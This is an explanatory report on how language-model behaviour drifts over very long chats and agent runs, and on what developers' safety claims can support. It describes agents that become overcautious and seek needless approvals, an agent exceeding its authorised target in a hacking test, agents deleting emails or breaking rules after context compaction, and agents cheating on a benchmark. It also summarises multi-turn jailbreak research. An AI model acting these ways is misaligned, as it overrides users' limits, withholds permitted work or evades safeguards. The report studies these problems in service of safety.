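# What AI developers can credibly claim about their models' behavior in very long sessions

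## What developers claim, and what counts as a very long session

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, as are software agents that write code or do office work with little supervision. The companies that develop these models make public claims about how they behave, for instance that a chatbot refers suicidal users to a crisis line, or that an agent stays within the limits its user has set. Most of the tests behind these claims are short, but much of the use is long, and a claim that is true early in a conversation can be false hundreds of messages later.

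OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged the problem on 26 August 2025, just after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described several layers of protection under the heading "What ChatGPT is designed to do". Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer in supportive language. It had also trained ChatGPT to direct anyone who expressed suicidal intent to professional help, which in the United States was the 988 crisis line. Classifiers, small models that scan text for a particular kind of content, blocked replies that went against this training. ChatGPT also suggested a break during "very long sessions".

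On the same page, OpenAI wrote that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example that ChatGPT may correctly name a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period may give an answer that goes against the safeguards. A spokesperson repeated the wording to a reporter the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

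OpenAI did not say after how many messages the safeguards weaken, how often this happens, or what counts as "very long". Unless the product switches models midway, the model has the same numerical weights at message 300 as at message 1, and only the text it is given has changed, so its training has not literally "degraded". A change in behavior caused by the accumulating text is called drift, and it can go in any direction. For example, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for software developers, has a section on agents that become increasingly cautious, so that they ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work.

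### What the model has in front of it

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. When a user sends a message, the product passes the conversation so far to the model, which uses it to write a reply. Everything available to the model at that point is its context, and the most it can take is its context window. 0DIN's *Gemini 3*, an entry on a scoreboard of AI models, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a context window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words.

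The context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the product. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, includes guidance on sensitive conversations in the system prompt for its Claude.ai site. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed the problem. An outside firm that builds its own product on the same model does not benefit from those updates unless it writes similar instructions. A claim about Claude.ai may therefore not hold for the same model used without that system prompt.

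A turn is one message in a conversation. Three hundred turns might mean 150 messages from each side, or 300 replies from the model and 300 messages from the user, so a count is of little use unless the reader knows which is meant. Developers of agents also use the word more loosely. In Anthropic's guide, a turn can be all the work an agent does before it reports back, and the user may wait a long time without hearing from it.

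When a session (one continuous conversation or agent run) outgrows the context window, products commonly use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. An instruction from the first hour then stays in context only if the summary includes it. Memory works between sessions, with the product storing information about a user or a task and giving some of it to the model in later ones.

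### A chat, an agent run and a year of use

A chat of 300 messages, half from each side, comes to 45,000 words if the user writes 50 words per message and the model writes 250. That is about 60,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. It fills only 6% of a million-token window, so no text has to be dropped. The model still has the system prompt and the user's first message in its context, so if its replies have changed by the end, missing text is not the reason.

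In a two-day agent run, by contrast, the user may write one message at the start, after which the model mostly reads files, program output and its own earlier work. A model that wrote 50 tokens a second without a pause would produce 8.6 million tokens in 48 hours. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish, but a busy run this long can easily overflow a million-token window and need compaction, perhaps many times. Developers now advertise work of roughly this length. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours, among the models' achievements.

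Agents also fail in different ways, because they act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may act for hours, days or even weeks, and notes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore began to monitor the trajectory, meaning all of a session's messages and actions judged together. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions on long runs.

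A year of remembered chats may contain no long session. Someone who starts one conversation a day and sends ten messages in each sends 3,650 messages in a year, but every conversation starts with a nearly empty context, and only memory connects them. Tests of single conversations, however long, would miss problems that develop from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has treated problems within and across conversations separately. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time and only where there is a serious safety concern. It distinguished these notes from general long-term memory and reported separate test results for long single conversations and for risk that builds up over several.

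The boundaries between these cases are not firm. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", which it calls always-on agents. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.) An always-on agent's session has no obvious end. There is also no standard length at which a session becomes "very long", so nobody can check a claim about long sessions unless it gives a figure in turns, tokens or hours.

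### Five types of claim

Public claims about a model's behavior fall into roughly five types:

1. Intent or design: the product is "designed to" avoid some harm.
2. Process: the developer trained the model for something, tested it or reviewed it.
3. Measured rate: the model behaved acceptably in a given share of cases on a test.
4. Comparison: the model does better than another, usually its predecessor.
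5. Guarantee: the model will not do a certain thing, or always does another.

Design claims concern what the developer was trying to do. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that when the model recognizes that a teenager may need support, "it is designed to reinforce healthy boundaries" and to encourage contact with parents, teachers or counselors. Written policies and training records could show this to be true. A transcript in which the model did the opposite would not quite show it to be false, since designs can fail, so the claim is easy to make. Strictly read, it assumes nothing about the length of a session. But parents will take it as a prediction of how the model will behave, and under advertising law it matters how consumers understand a claim. If the prediction doesn't specify a length, it covers sessions of any length. The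 claim may also be wrong about the design itself, because if a developer has trained and tested a behavior only in short conversations, it is doubtful that it has designed the behavior for long ones at all.

Process claims are easier to check, at least for someone with access to the records. In the same card, OpenAI says it trained the model "not to engage in romantic roleplay" with users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Google (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that reviews and approves model releases, and continuous monitoring after launch. A bad conversation later would not make these claims false. But readers are meant to infer from them how the model will behave in use, and that inference rests on an assumption about length. "Tested for" is reassuring only if the test resembled the use, and the phrase leaves out how long the test conversations were. OpenAI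 made this point in July 2026, writing that a useful evaluation should reflect the "horizon length" of real deployment, that is, how long the runs go on.

A measured rate depends on the test used. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time to single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and 86% of the time in conversations of several turns. The gap cannot all be attributed to length, because the longer test also set different demands, such as asking clarifying questions where needed and offering resources without being overbearing. In another test, the model took over real conversations that older Claude models had begun, sometimes badly, and responded appropriately 91% of the time, so the rate does not fall steadily as conversations grow longer. The 98.6% figure comes from single messages and should not be quoted as Claude's rate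 for conversations about suicide.

Counting by message can also mislead. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. If each reply had a 99% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, a conversation with 100 replies would have only about a 37% chance of containing no bad ones. Real failures probably cluster, which would leave more conversations clean but put more bad replies in the rest. Even so, a model with an excellent rate per message could still fail in many long sessions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) at least specifies that its rate of over 95% reliability is for "longer conversations".

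Some claims are worded like rates but don't specify what is being counted. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that its measures against misuse "are able to curtail a majority of the risk". A majority means more than half, but without a unit for risk, it is hard to see what result could contradict the claim, in a short session or a long one.

Five of the seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, compare the model with earlier ones. One of these comparisons mentions length, describing Astra as more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), "including across longer trajectories". Such a claim is true if the new model did better than the old one on the same test under the same conditions, even if both did badly. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that safe responses in long single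 conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, but it gave no starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

Comparisons also go out of date. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and test sets change. A new model can also perform worse than its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card for OpenAI's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the models' refusals in response.

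A new model may improve by different amounts in short and long conversations, and a comparison that leaves out length doesn't show this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. A model could also improve in short conversations but not in long ones. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated, partly from real conversations, that undesired responses in several sensitive areas had become 65% to 80% less frequent. An average like that can fall by two thirds without any improvement in the longest conversations, if they account for few enough of the failures.

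A developer can make a guarantee in the plain present tense, without the words "will not". In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that replies which its classifiers identify as going against the safety training "are automatically blocked". No number of good conversations can prove a guarantee, because a single counterexample, at any length, would make it false. Guarantees therefore depend more than any other type of claim on behavior being the same in every session. A few paragraphs later, OpenAI admitted that some content that should have been blocked had got through, usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious it was. Those failures contradict the guarantee, unless it is read as covering only the replies that the classifiers correctly identify. Anthropic was more careful about the cybersecurity safeguards on its June 2026 models, calling them "extremely difficult (though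 not impossible)" to break, which is a kind of claim that evidence can support.

Readers can easily mistake a measured rate of zero for a guarantee. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. In the same passage, OpenAI invites customers to delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". OpenAI is much more guarded in the system card, which apparently covers the same test and whose caveats it expanded six days after release. There it warns that a zero rate does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings, since the test involved two planted targets in unusually hard hacking exercises. A customer who reads only the launch page and then leaves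 Astra to work alone for two days is relying on a guarantee that OpenAI did not give.

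## Why behavior shifts as a session grows, and what has been shown to steady it

A model's weights don't change during a session, so drift must come from the text the product feeds it. Researchers have proposed five explanations. Early instructions may lose influence as text accumulates. The model may continue patterns from its own earlier replies, or its internal state may move away from the assistant character it learned in training. Its developers may have trained it mainly on shorter conversations. Finally, compaction may delete an instruction or a warning sign.

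Several of these causes can operate at once, but a developer needs to know which ones are present because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, repeating the system prompt does not restore a user's remark that compaction has deleted.

### Early instructions lose influence

A model produces each new token using attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the result. The weights sum to one, so giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for the others. If a model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of 1,000 tokens would receive 10% of it in a context of 10,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 100,000.

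Real models don't spread their attention evenly. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from Meta. The share stayed almost constant within each reply but dropped from one turn to the next. Instruction-following weakened over the same conversations, but as the paper acknowledges, this shows only that the two happened together.

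Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small open models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then compared the activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. Any difference in activations over the shared text had to come from the prompts. This difference shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the trained models. At α = 0.6, each doubling of the text removes about a third of the difference. The measurements stop at around 2,000 tokens, so it would be rash to extend the curve to a million. Xiang also proved that under certain conditions the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t, but the bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths measured.

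In a real conversation, the system prompt also shapes the model's replies, which stay in the context. If the prompt asks for French, the earlier French replies may keep the model writing in French after the direct effect of the instruction has faded.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in 4,416 simulated debugging sessions. Early in each session, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as starting every reply with "STATUS:", and five were prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth user message and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included a required incident number every time. A monitor that checked only for required text would have missed this decline. Of the four models with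 data this detailed, three, including Mistral, showed the same asymmetry. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout.

Gamage attributes the asymmetry to diluted attention, but the model's own replies may also have contributed. Each reply that opens with "STATUS:" gives the model an example to copy in the next one, even if the policy file no longer has much influence. A reply without bullet points is a less noticeable example, and the first reply that has them sets the opposite one.

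Gamage chose formatting rules because safety training doesn't reinforce them and a program can check them. They stand in for security rules, such as never disclosing credentials, but it is untested whether security rules fade at the same rate. A refusal that the developer trained into the model may well last longer than a formatting rule.

In Gamage's experiment, the number of tokens in the context predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. Attention in LLaMA2-7B, however, dropped between turns. Since it is unresolved whether tokens or turns matter more, a developer who claims good behavior "for 200 turns" should also give the length in tokens. The kind of text mattered too. In the two models where Gamage compared technical tool descriptions with neutral filler of similar length, the technical content accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. A test padded with neutral text could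 therefore make a model look steadier than it would be in real work.

### Reminders

One possible remedy is to force the model's attention toward the prompt. When Xiang did this, the models followed instructions better, but they predicted text slightly less well and began to echo the instruction's wording. Only someone with access to a model's internals can make this change.

Anyone can repeat an instruction, and doing so usually improves compliance. In Gamage's experiment, restating the rules before compliance had collapsed restored it. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that repeating an instruction at the end of a prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%. But the effect may wear off. The same paper describes SEQUOR, a test in which models had to follow rules over a 50-turn dialogue. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by more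 than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% with several at once. Replacing a rule midway restored the initial level, but compliance then declined faster than before.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations, each with 14 messages from each side. One of four models played a student with ADHD, and all four rated how strongly the symptoms showed. Without reminders, the portrayal drifted. Repeating the full description of the student at intervals reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Reminders given only after drift appeared worked no better than those on a fixed schedule.

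A separate model that monitored the conversation and wrote specific corrections did much better, reducing drift by 87%. But the researchers gave this monitor the student's ratings, item by item, on the same scale they used to measure drift, so in effect it was steering the student toward the scores being measured. No method removed drift completely. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not confined to old or small ones. None of these percentages carries over to responding safely to a suicidal user, which is a different task from playing a student consistently.

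### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift levels off as a session grows. If so, a developer could test up to the plateau and argue that longer sessions would be no worse. If drift kept growing instead, test results could not support claims about sessions longer than those tested.

They compare each model with a reference, GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation together with the user's original goal. Both models assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the measure of drift at turn t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

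D_t = Σ q_t(y) · log(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

Here q_t(y) and p_t(y) are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1, respectively, give to a continuation y, and the sum runs over all continuations. D_t is zero if the two probabilities are equal for every continuation, and grows as the tested model favors text that GPT-4.1 would be unlikely to write.

In one task, the models rewrote a passage for eight rounds under fixed rules while the user asked for changes that increasingly conflicted with the rules. In the other, they played customers of a shop or an airline for about ten rounds. Divergence went up and down in both tasks, without a sustained rise. To estimate where it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

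D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t + noise

If b is negative, high values tend to fall afterward, and the expected change is zero at D* = −a/b. Every estimate of b was negative, which the researchers interpret as a force pulling the model back toward D*.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If D_t were only noise around a fixed average, b would be about −1, because an unusually high value is usually followed by an ordinary one. Three of the six estimates are within 0.05 of −1, so the data are consistent with a model that doesn't drift much in eight rounds. They don't show that anything would pull it back if it did. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.4, which taken literally means that D_t would overshoot further each round and never settle.

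The effect of reminders is also less clear than the paper suggests. Reminders at the fourth and seventh rounds lowered the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings by 16% to 27%. Dongre and colleagues also describe a consistent fall in D*, but their own estimates fell only for Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.4 to 17.6, and rose for Llama 3.1 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7. They also give two very different baseline divergences for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.8 in one place and 0.42 in another.

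Even if drift does level off in these tasks, that is almost no evidence about rare harmful replies. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 messages early in a session and once in 100 later, with no other change in its behavior. If the reference model stays at one in 10,000, the increase adds only about 0.04 to the divergence (0.01 × ln 100 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036). The simulated customers' divergence averaged between 5.8 and 6.9, so a hundredfold rise in harmful replies would be too small to distinguish from noise. The reference model, GPT-4.1, also reads the same conversation, and if it went wrong in the same way as the tested model, the divergence would be zero.

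None of the tasks involved a dangerous request, and Dongre and colleagues leave safety-critical settings to future work. A developer therefore can't cite the plateau they found to support a claim about how a model behaves with suicidal users in 300-message conversations.

### The model follows its own earlier replies

A language model learns to continue text, and late in a session it has written much of that text itself. *Rhea* (2025) describes how early errors carry over into later replies and how the model's own output can outweigh the user's instructions. It proposes an attention mechanism that keeps standing instructions intact and uses only relevant parts of the history, and reports better scores on benchmarks of long conversations.

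Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They studied adversarial dialogues of up to seven exchanges, designed to obtain content that a model should refuse. In some tests they kept the final request the same and changed only the history. Placing a refusal in the earlier dialogue made the model less likely to comply at the end, especially if the refusal came late. Removing the history reduced the failure rate by roughly a quarter. So a model's tendency to follow its own precedent can steady its behavior as well as unsettle it.

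Li and colleagues treat the dialogue as moving the model through a space of internal states, where a boundary separates refusing from complying. They tracked this movement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by measuring the strength of its "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that is strong when a model refuses. In the final layer, this strength was 2.35 when the model received a harmful request directly. In the adversarial dialogue, it was 0.13 after the first exchange, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

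The researchers describe both a steady movement away from refusal and abrupt transitions. In these figures, the abrupt change comes first and accounts for about 94% of the fall, and only small steps follow. The dialogue's opening message was also worded differently from the direct request, so some of the initial drop may not come from accumulated history. This abrupt drop is a different problem from the slow weakening of safeguards that OpenAI described in August 2025. A short adversarial test could detect the abrupt drop, but a long test with cooperative users might miss it entirely.

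A developer could in principle monitor the refusal signal during a session. Li and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, because harmless technical discussions and creative writing also produce low values. They suggest combining it with signs that the model has taken on a role introduced earlier in the dialogue.

A model can also follow earlier replies that it didn't write. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed conversations to Google's Gemma 3 as though it had written the replies. One was about whether the AI was conscious, and in another the AI ended up describing itself as a god. The researchers had already found a direction in the model's activations that separated true answers from false ones. After a few exchanges, this direction flipped for questions related to the conversation,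 so that false answers looked true and true ones false. It remained mostly reliable for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. A science-fiction story clearly labeled as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adopting the role that the conversation implies.

### Movement away from the assistant character

Language models can write in the voice of many characters, and developers train them to write as one in particular, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They computed the axis in four steps:

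1. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role under five different prompts.
2. A separate model judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't express it enough.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave a vector (a list of numbers) for each role. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self.
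4. They subtracted the average of the fully expressed role vectors from the ordinary vector. The result is the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model was to its usual character.

Three stronger models then played users in conversations with at most 15 replies from the tested model. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

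The user's latest message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, so session length does not seem to have been the main factor. Emotional disclosures and requests that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away from the assistant end, while practical questions kept it there. A model might be steady through 300 messages about code and then shift within a few messages when the user starts to confide in it. Tests on long coding sessions, however many, would therefore be poor evidence for a claim about how a model behaves when giving emotional support.

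A position far from the assistant end does not make a reply harmful, but it raises the risk. In two-message tests, Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between the distance from that end and the rate of harmful answers to the next question. They then tried to limit the movement, with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers of the network, it replaces the activation h with

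h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is a minimum. If the position is above τ, nothing happens. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it back to τ. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful answers. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction still leaves many harmful replies. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result probably overstates the benefit.

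The 60% figure does not come from long sessions, for which Lu and colleagues offer only case studies. They replayed conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on. In one, Llama's replies without capping had ended up endorsing a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its replies acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. These results are encouraging, but they come from too few conversations to establish a rate, and none of the models was at the frontier.

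Lampinen and colleagues showed that pushing a model along a fixed direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Lu and colleagues calibrated their cap on single answers, so a developer would need to test it deep into long sessions before relying on it.

### Training on shorter conversations

Safety training may have included too few long conversations to keep behavior steady in long sessions. This is plausible, since long examples are expensive to produce and grade, but the evidence is indirect. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on short conversations and the other on long ones, and compare them in long sessions.

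Abdulhai and colleagues, cited by Leins and colleagues, trained models on whole conversations, rewarding them for staying consistent over many turns, and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. This result doesn't show that short training conversations had caused the inconsistency. Xiang's experiments suggest that such conversations can't be the whole explanation, because the trace of a prompt also faded in untrained networks.

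Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how often agents compacted their context during long tasks. Frequent compaction made GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, worse at replicating research papers. It made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold about a million tokens. Developers may have trained the models with larger windows on more sessions that continue after compaction, or these newer models may write better summaries. The study could not separate the two explanations.

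### Compaction drops rules and warning signs

An instruction that has lost influence is still in the context, but compaction can remove an instruction altogether. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, which took place at 100,000 tokens. After compaction, the researchers sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's condition.

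Restating the condition straight after compaction reduced the number to 13. Those 13 may have remained because some summaries also changed the task. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional emails and spam, which conflicted with the reminder to wait.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that models broke a rule after compaction because the rule was missing from their context. Seven models received a rule, did unrelated work and then received a request that the rule prohibited. As long as the rule was in context, none of them broke it. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. In a further test with GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and the same summary with the rule restored led to none. The violation rate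 depended mainly on which model wrote the summary, and much less on which model acted on it.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction therefore weakens the claim that an agent stays within its user's limits more than it weakens the claim that the agent refuses dangerous requests. Chen used fairly short histories and forced the summaries to be very brief, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for products in use.

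Salle and colleagues' experiments are closer to real work. In one, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or submitting a wrapper around the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the agents were explicitly told to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.5 rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.7. Part of the increase may reflect a changing mix of models, since the models that summarize most often produce most of the late summaries.

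Some of the agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain the cheating. For most models, the score on the finished work hardly depended on how often compaction happened. Agents could reread their files to see what they had built, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A benchmark that scores only the finished work would therefore not show that the rules were gone.

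The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions between users and agents, from which Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Published studies have tested three remedies for lost rules. Chen put the rule back into the context after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Placing the rule in the system message, which compaction left untouched, also prevented the increase in violations. Both methods require someone to have already identified the rule. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that finds users' standing instructions in the conversation and appends them to the summary. It preserved more than 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction, and models then followed them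 93% to 96% of the time.

Warning signs are harder to preserve in a summary because they don't look like instructions. A user might say in the first hour that life has become pointless, and much later ask a question that would be harmless from anyone else. A summary written to keep the task going could easily leave out the earlier remark. The compaction experiments tested rules and preferences, so how often such remarks survive is unknown.

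### What developers have added to their products

OpenAI's safety summaries address a similar loss between conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and mental health professionals advised on when it should do so and how much earlier context is relevant. When OpenAI introduced the summaries in May 2026, it reported that safe responses across several conversations had improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These figures were for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. In long single conversations, the improvement was 50% for suicide and self-harm but only 16% for harm to others.

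OpenAI did not report the starting rates or say how long the conversations were. It changed its policies and training as well as adding the summaries, so the results don't show how much the summaries contributed. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so at least some contained errors. Those errors could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in a later conversation. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between replies with and without the summaries.

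Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude.ai describe a long-conversation reminder, a text that the product can add to a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions, but they include no results on how well it works. The experiments on reminders suggest that such a text probably helps somewhat. However, they used other wordings and tasks, so Anthropic could not cite them as evidence of how Claude responds to a user in crisis.

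OpenAI likewise did not say what effect ChatGPT's break suggestions had when it announced them. A break prompt is aimed at the user and does not change the model's context. If someone returns after ten minutes and continues the same conversation, the accumulated text is still there, so there is no reason to expect the model to behave differently. Starting a new conversation would clear that text, apart from anything carried over by memory. Some laws now require break reminders, but complying with them does not show that a model's replies in long sessions are any safer.

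## Experiments within a single long session

Lengthening a session also changes its content, so researchers studying how length affects a model must decide what to hold constant. Most choose one of two designs.

In a fixed-input experiment, the researcher prepares a long text in advance, places a test request before or after it, and records what the model does. Every model gets the same text, and the request is the same at every length, so any consistent change in behavior must come from the added text. The experiment includes no real back-and-forth, since the model wrote none of the text and nobody responds to its answer. Some researchers, including Lampinen and colleagues, get closer to real use by replaying an earlier chat as though the model had written the assistant's side.

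With a simulated user, a second language model plays a person with a goal or a set of problems and responds to whatever the tested model writes. A bad early reply can now lead to worse ones later, but the researcher no longer controls the text. By the fiftieth reply, the conversation is longer, the topic and the user's tone may have changed, and the model has its own earlier replies to follow, so the researcher can't easily tell which of these mattered. Results also depend on the character being played. Hua (2025), in *AI Induced Psychosis*, noted that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly with the overeager truth-seeker that one benchmark simulates, but quite well with the characters in Hua's own tests.

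A compromise is to script the user's messages and let the model write its own replies. Every model then receives the same messages in the same order, but the messages don't change in response to the model's replies, as a real person's would.

### Fixed text around a request

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents simulated tools and tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks for comparison. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that task difficulty alone would not explain failures at greater length.

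They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and in one case 800,000. It came in four types: random tokens, fiction unrelated to the task, reference text on a related topic, and descriptions of other tasks. The padding went either before the task, like material left over from earlier work, or after it, like documents that a user adds later. With random tokens after the task, refusals of harmful tasks changed as follows:

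| Model | Context window | Refusals without padding | Refusals with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | about 5% | about 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | about 80% | about 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | very high | no decrease |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | fairly low | slightly lower at first, then a jump near the model's limit |

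The paper gives two figures for Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. The abstract puts it at about 10%, while the results section says it halved. On either figure, Grok's refusal rate fell while GPT-4.1-nano's rose on the same test.

Grok refused less often in longer contexts, but it also became less able to complete tasks, so fewer refusals did not mean that it did more harm. Its score on harmful tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmless ones fell to zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but this was not clearly a sign of caution. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. A developer who reports a refusal rate for long contexts should therefore also report how well the model does harmless work at the same length.

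In a small share of cases, an agent began a harmful task, used some of its tools and only then refused. The proportion of these late refusals grew with length, especially for Grok. In a real system, such an agent might already have gathered information about a victim before refusing. A test that recorded only whether the agent eventually refused would still count this as a success.

The type and position of the padding also affected the results. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction and the fewest when it was a list of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance declined faster when the padding came after the task, perhaps because the model then had to act on instructions far back in its context. None of the four types of padding looks much like a real agent session, which would contain code, program output and the agent's own earlier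 decisions. The experiment therefore shows that refusals can be unstable in long contexts, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in real agent sessions.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests with 0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of surrounding text. When the context contained the request in plain words, the average share of safe responses was 100%, 96% and 95%, respectively. Much of this small drop comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens would be 97%.

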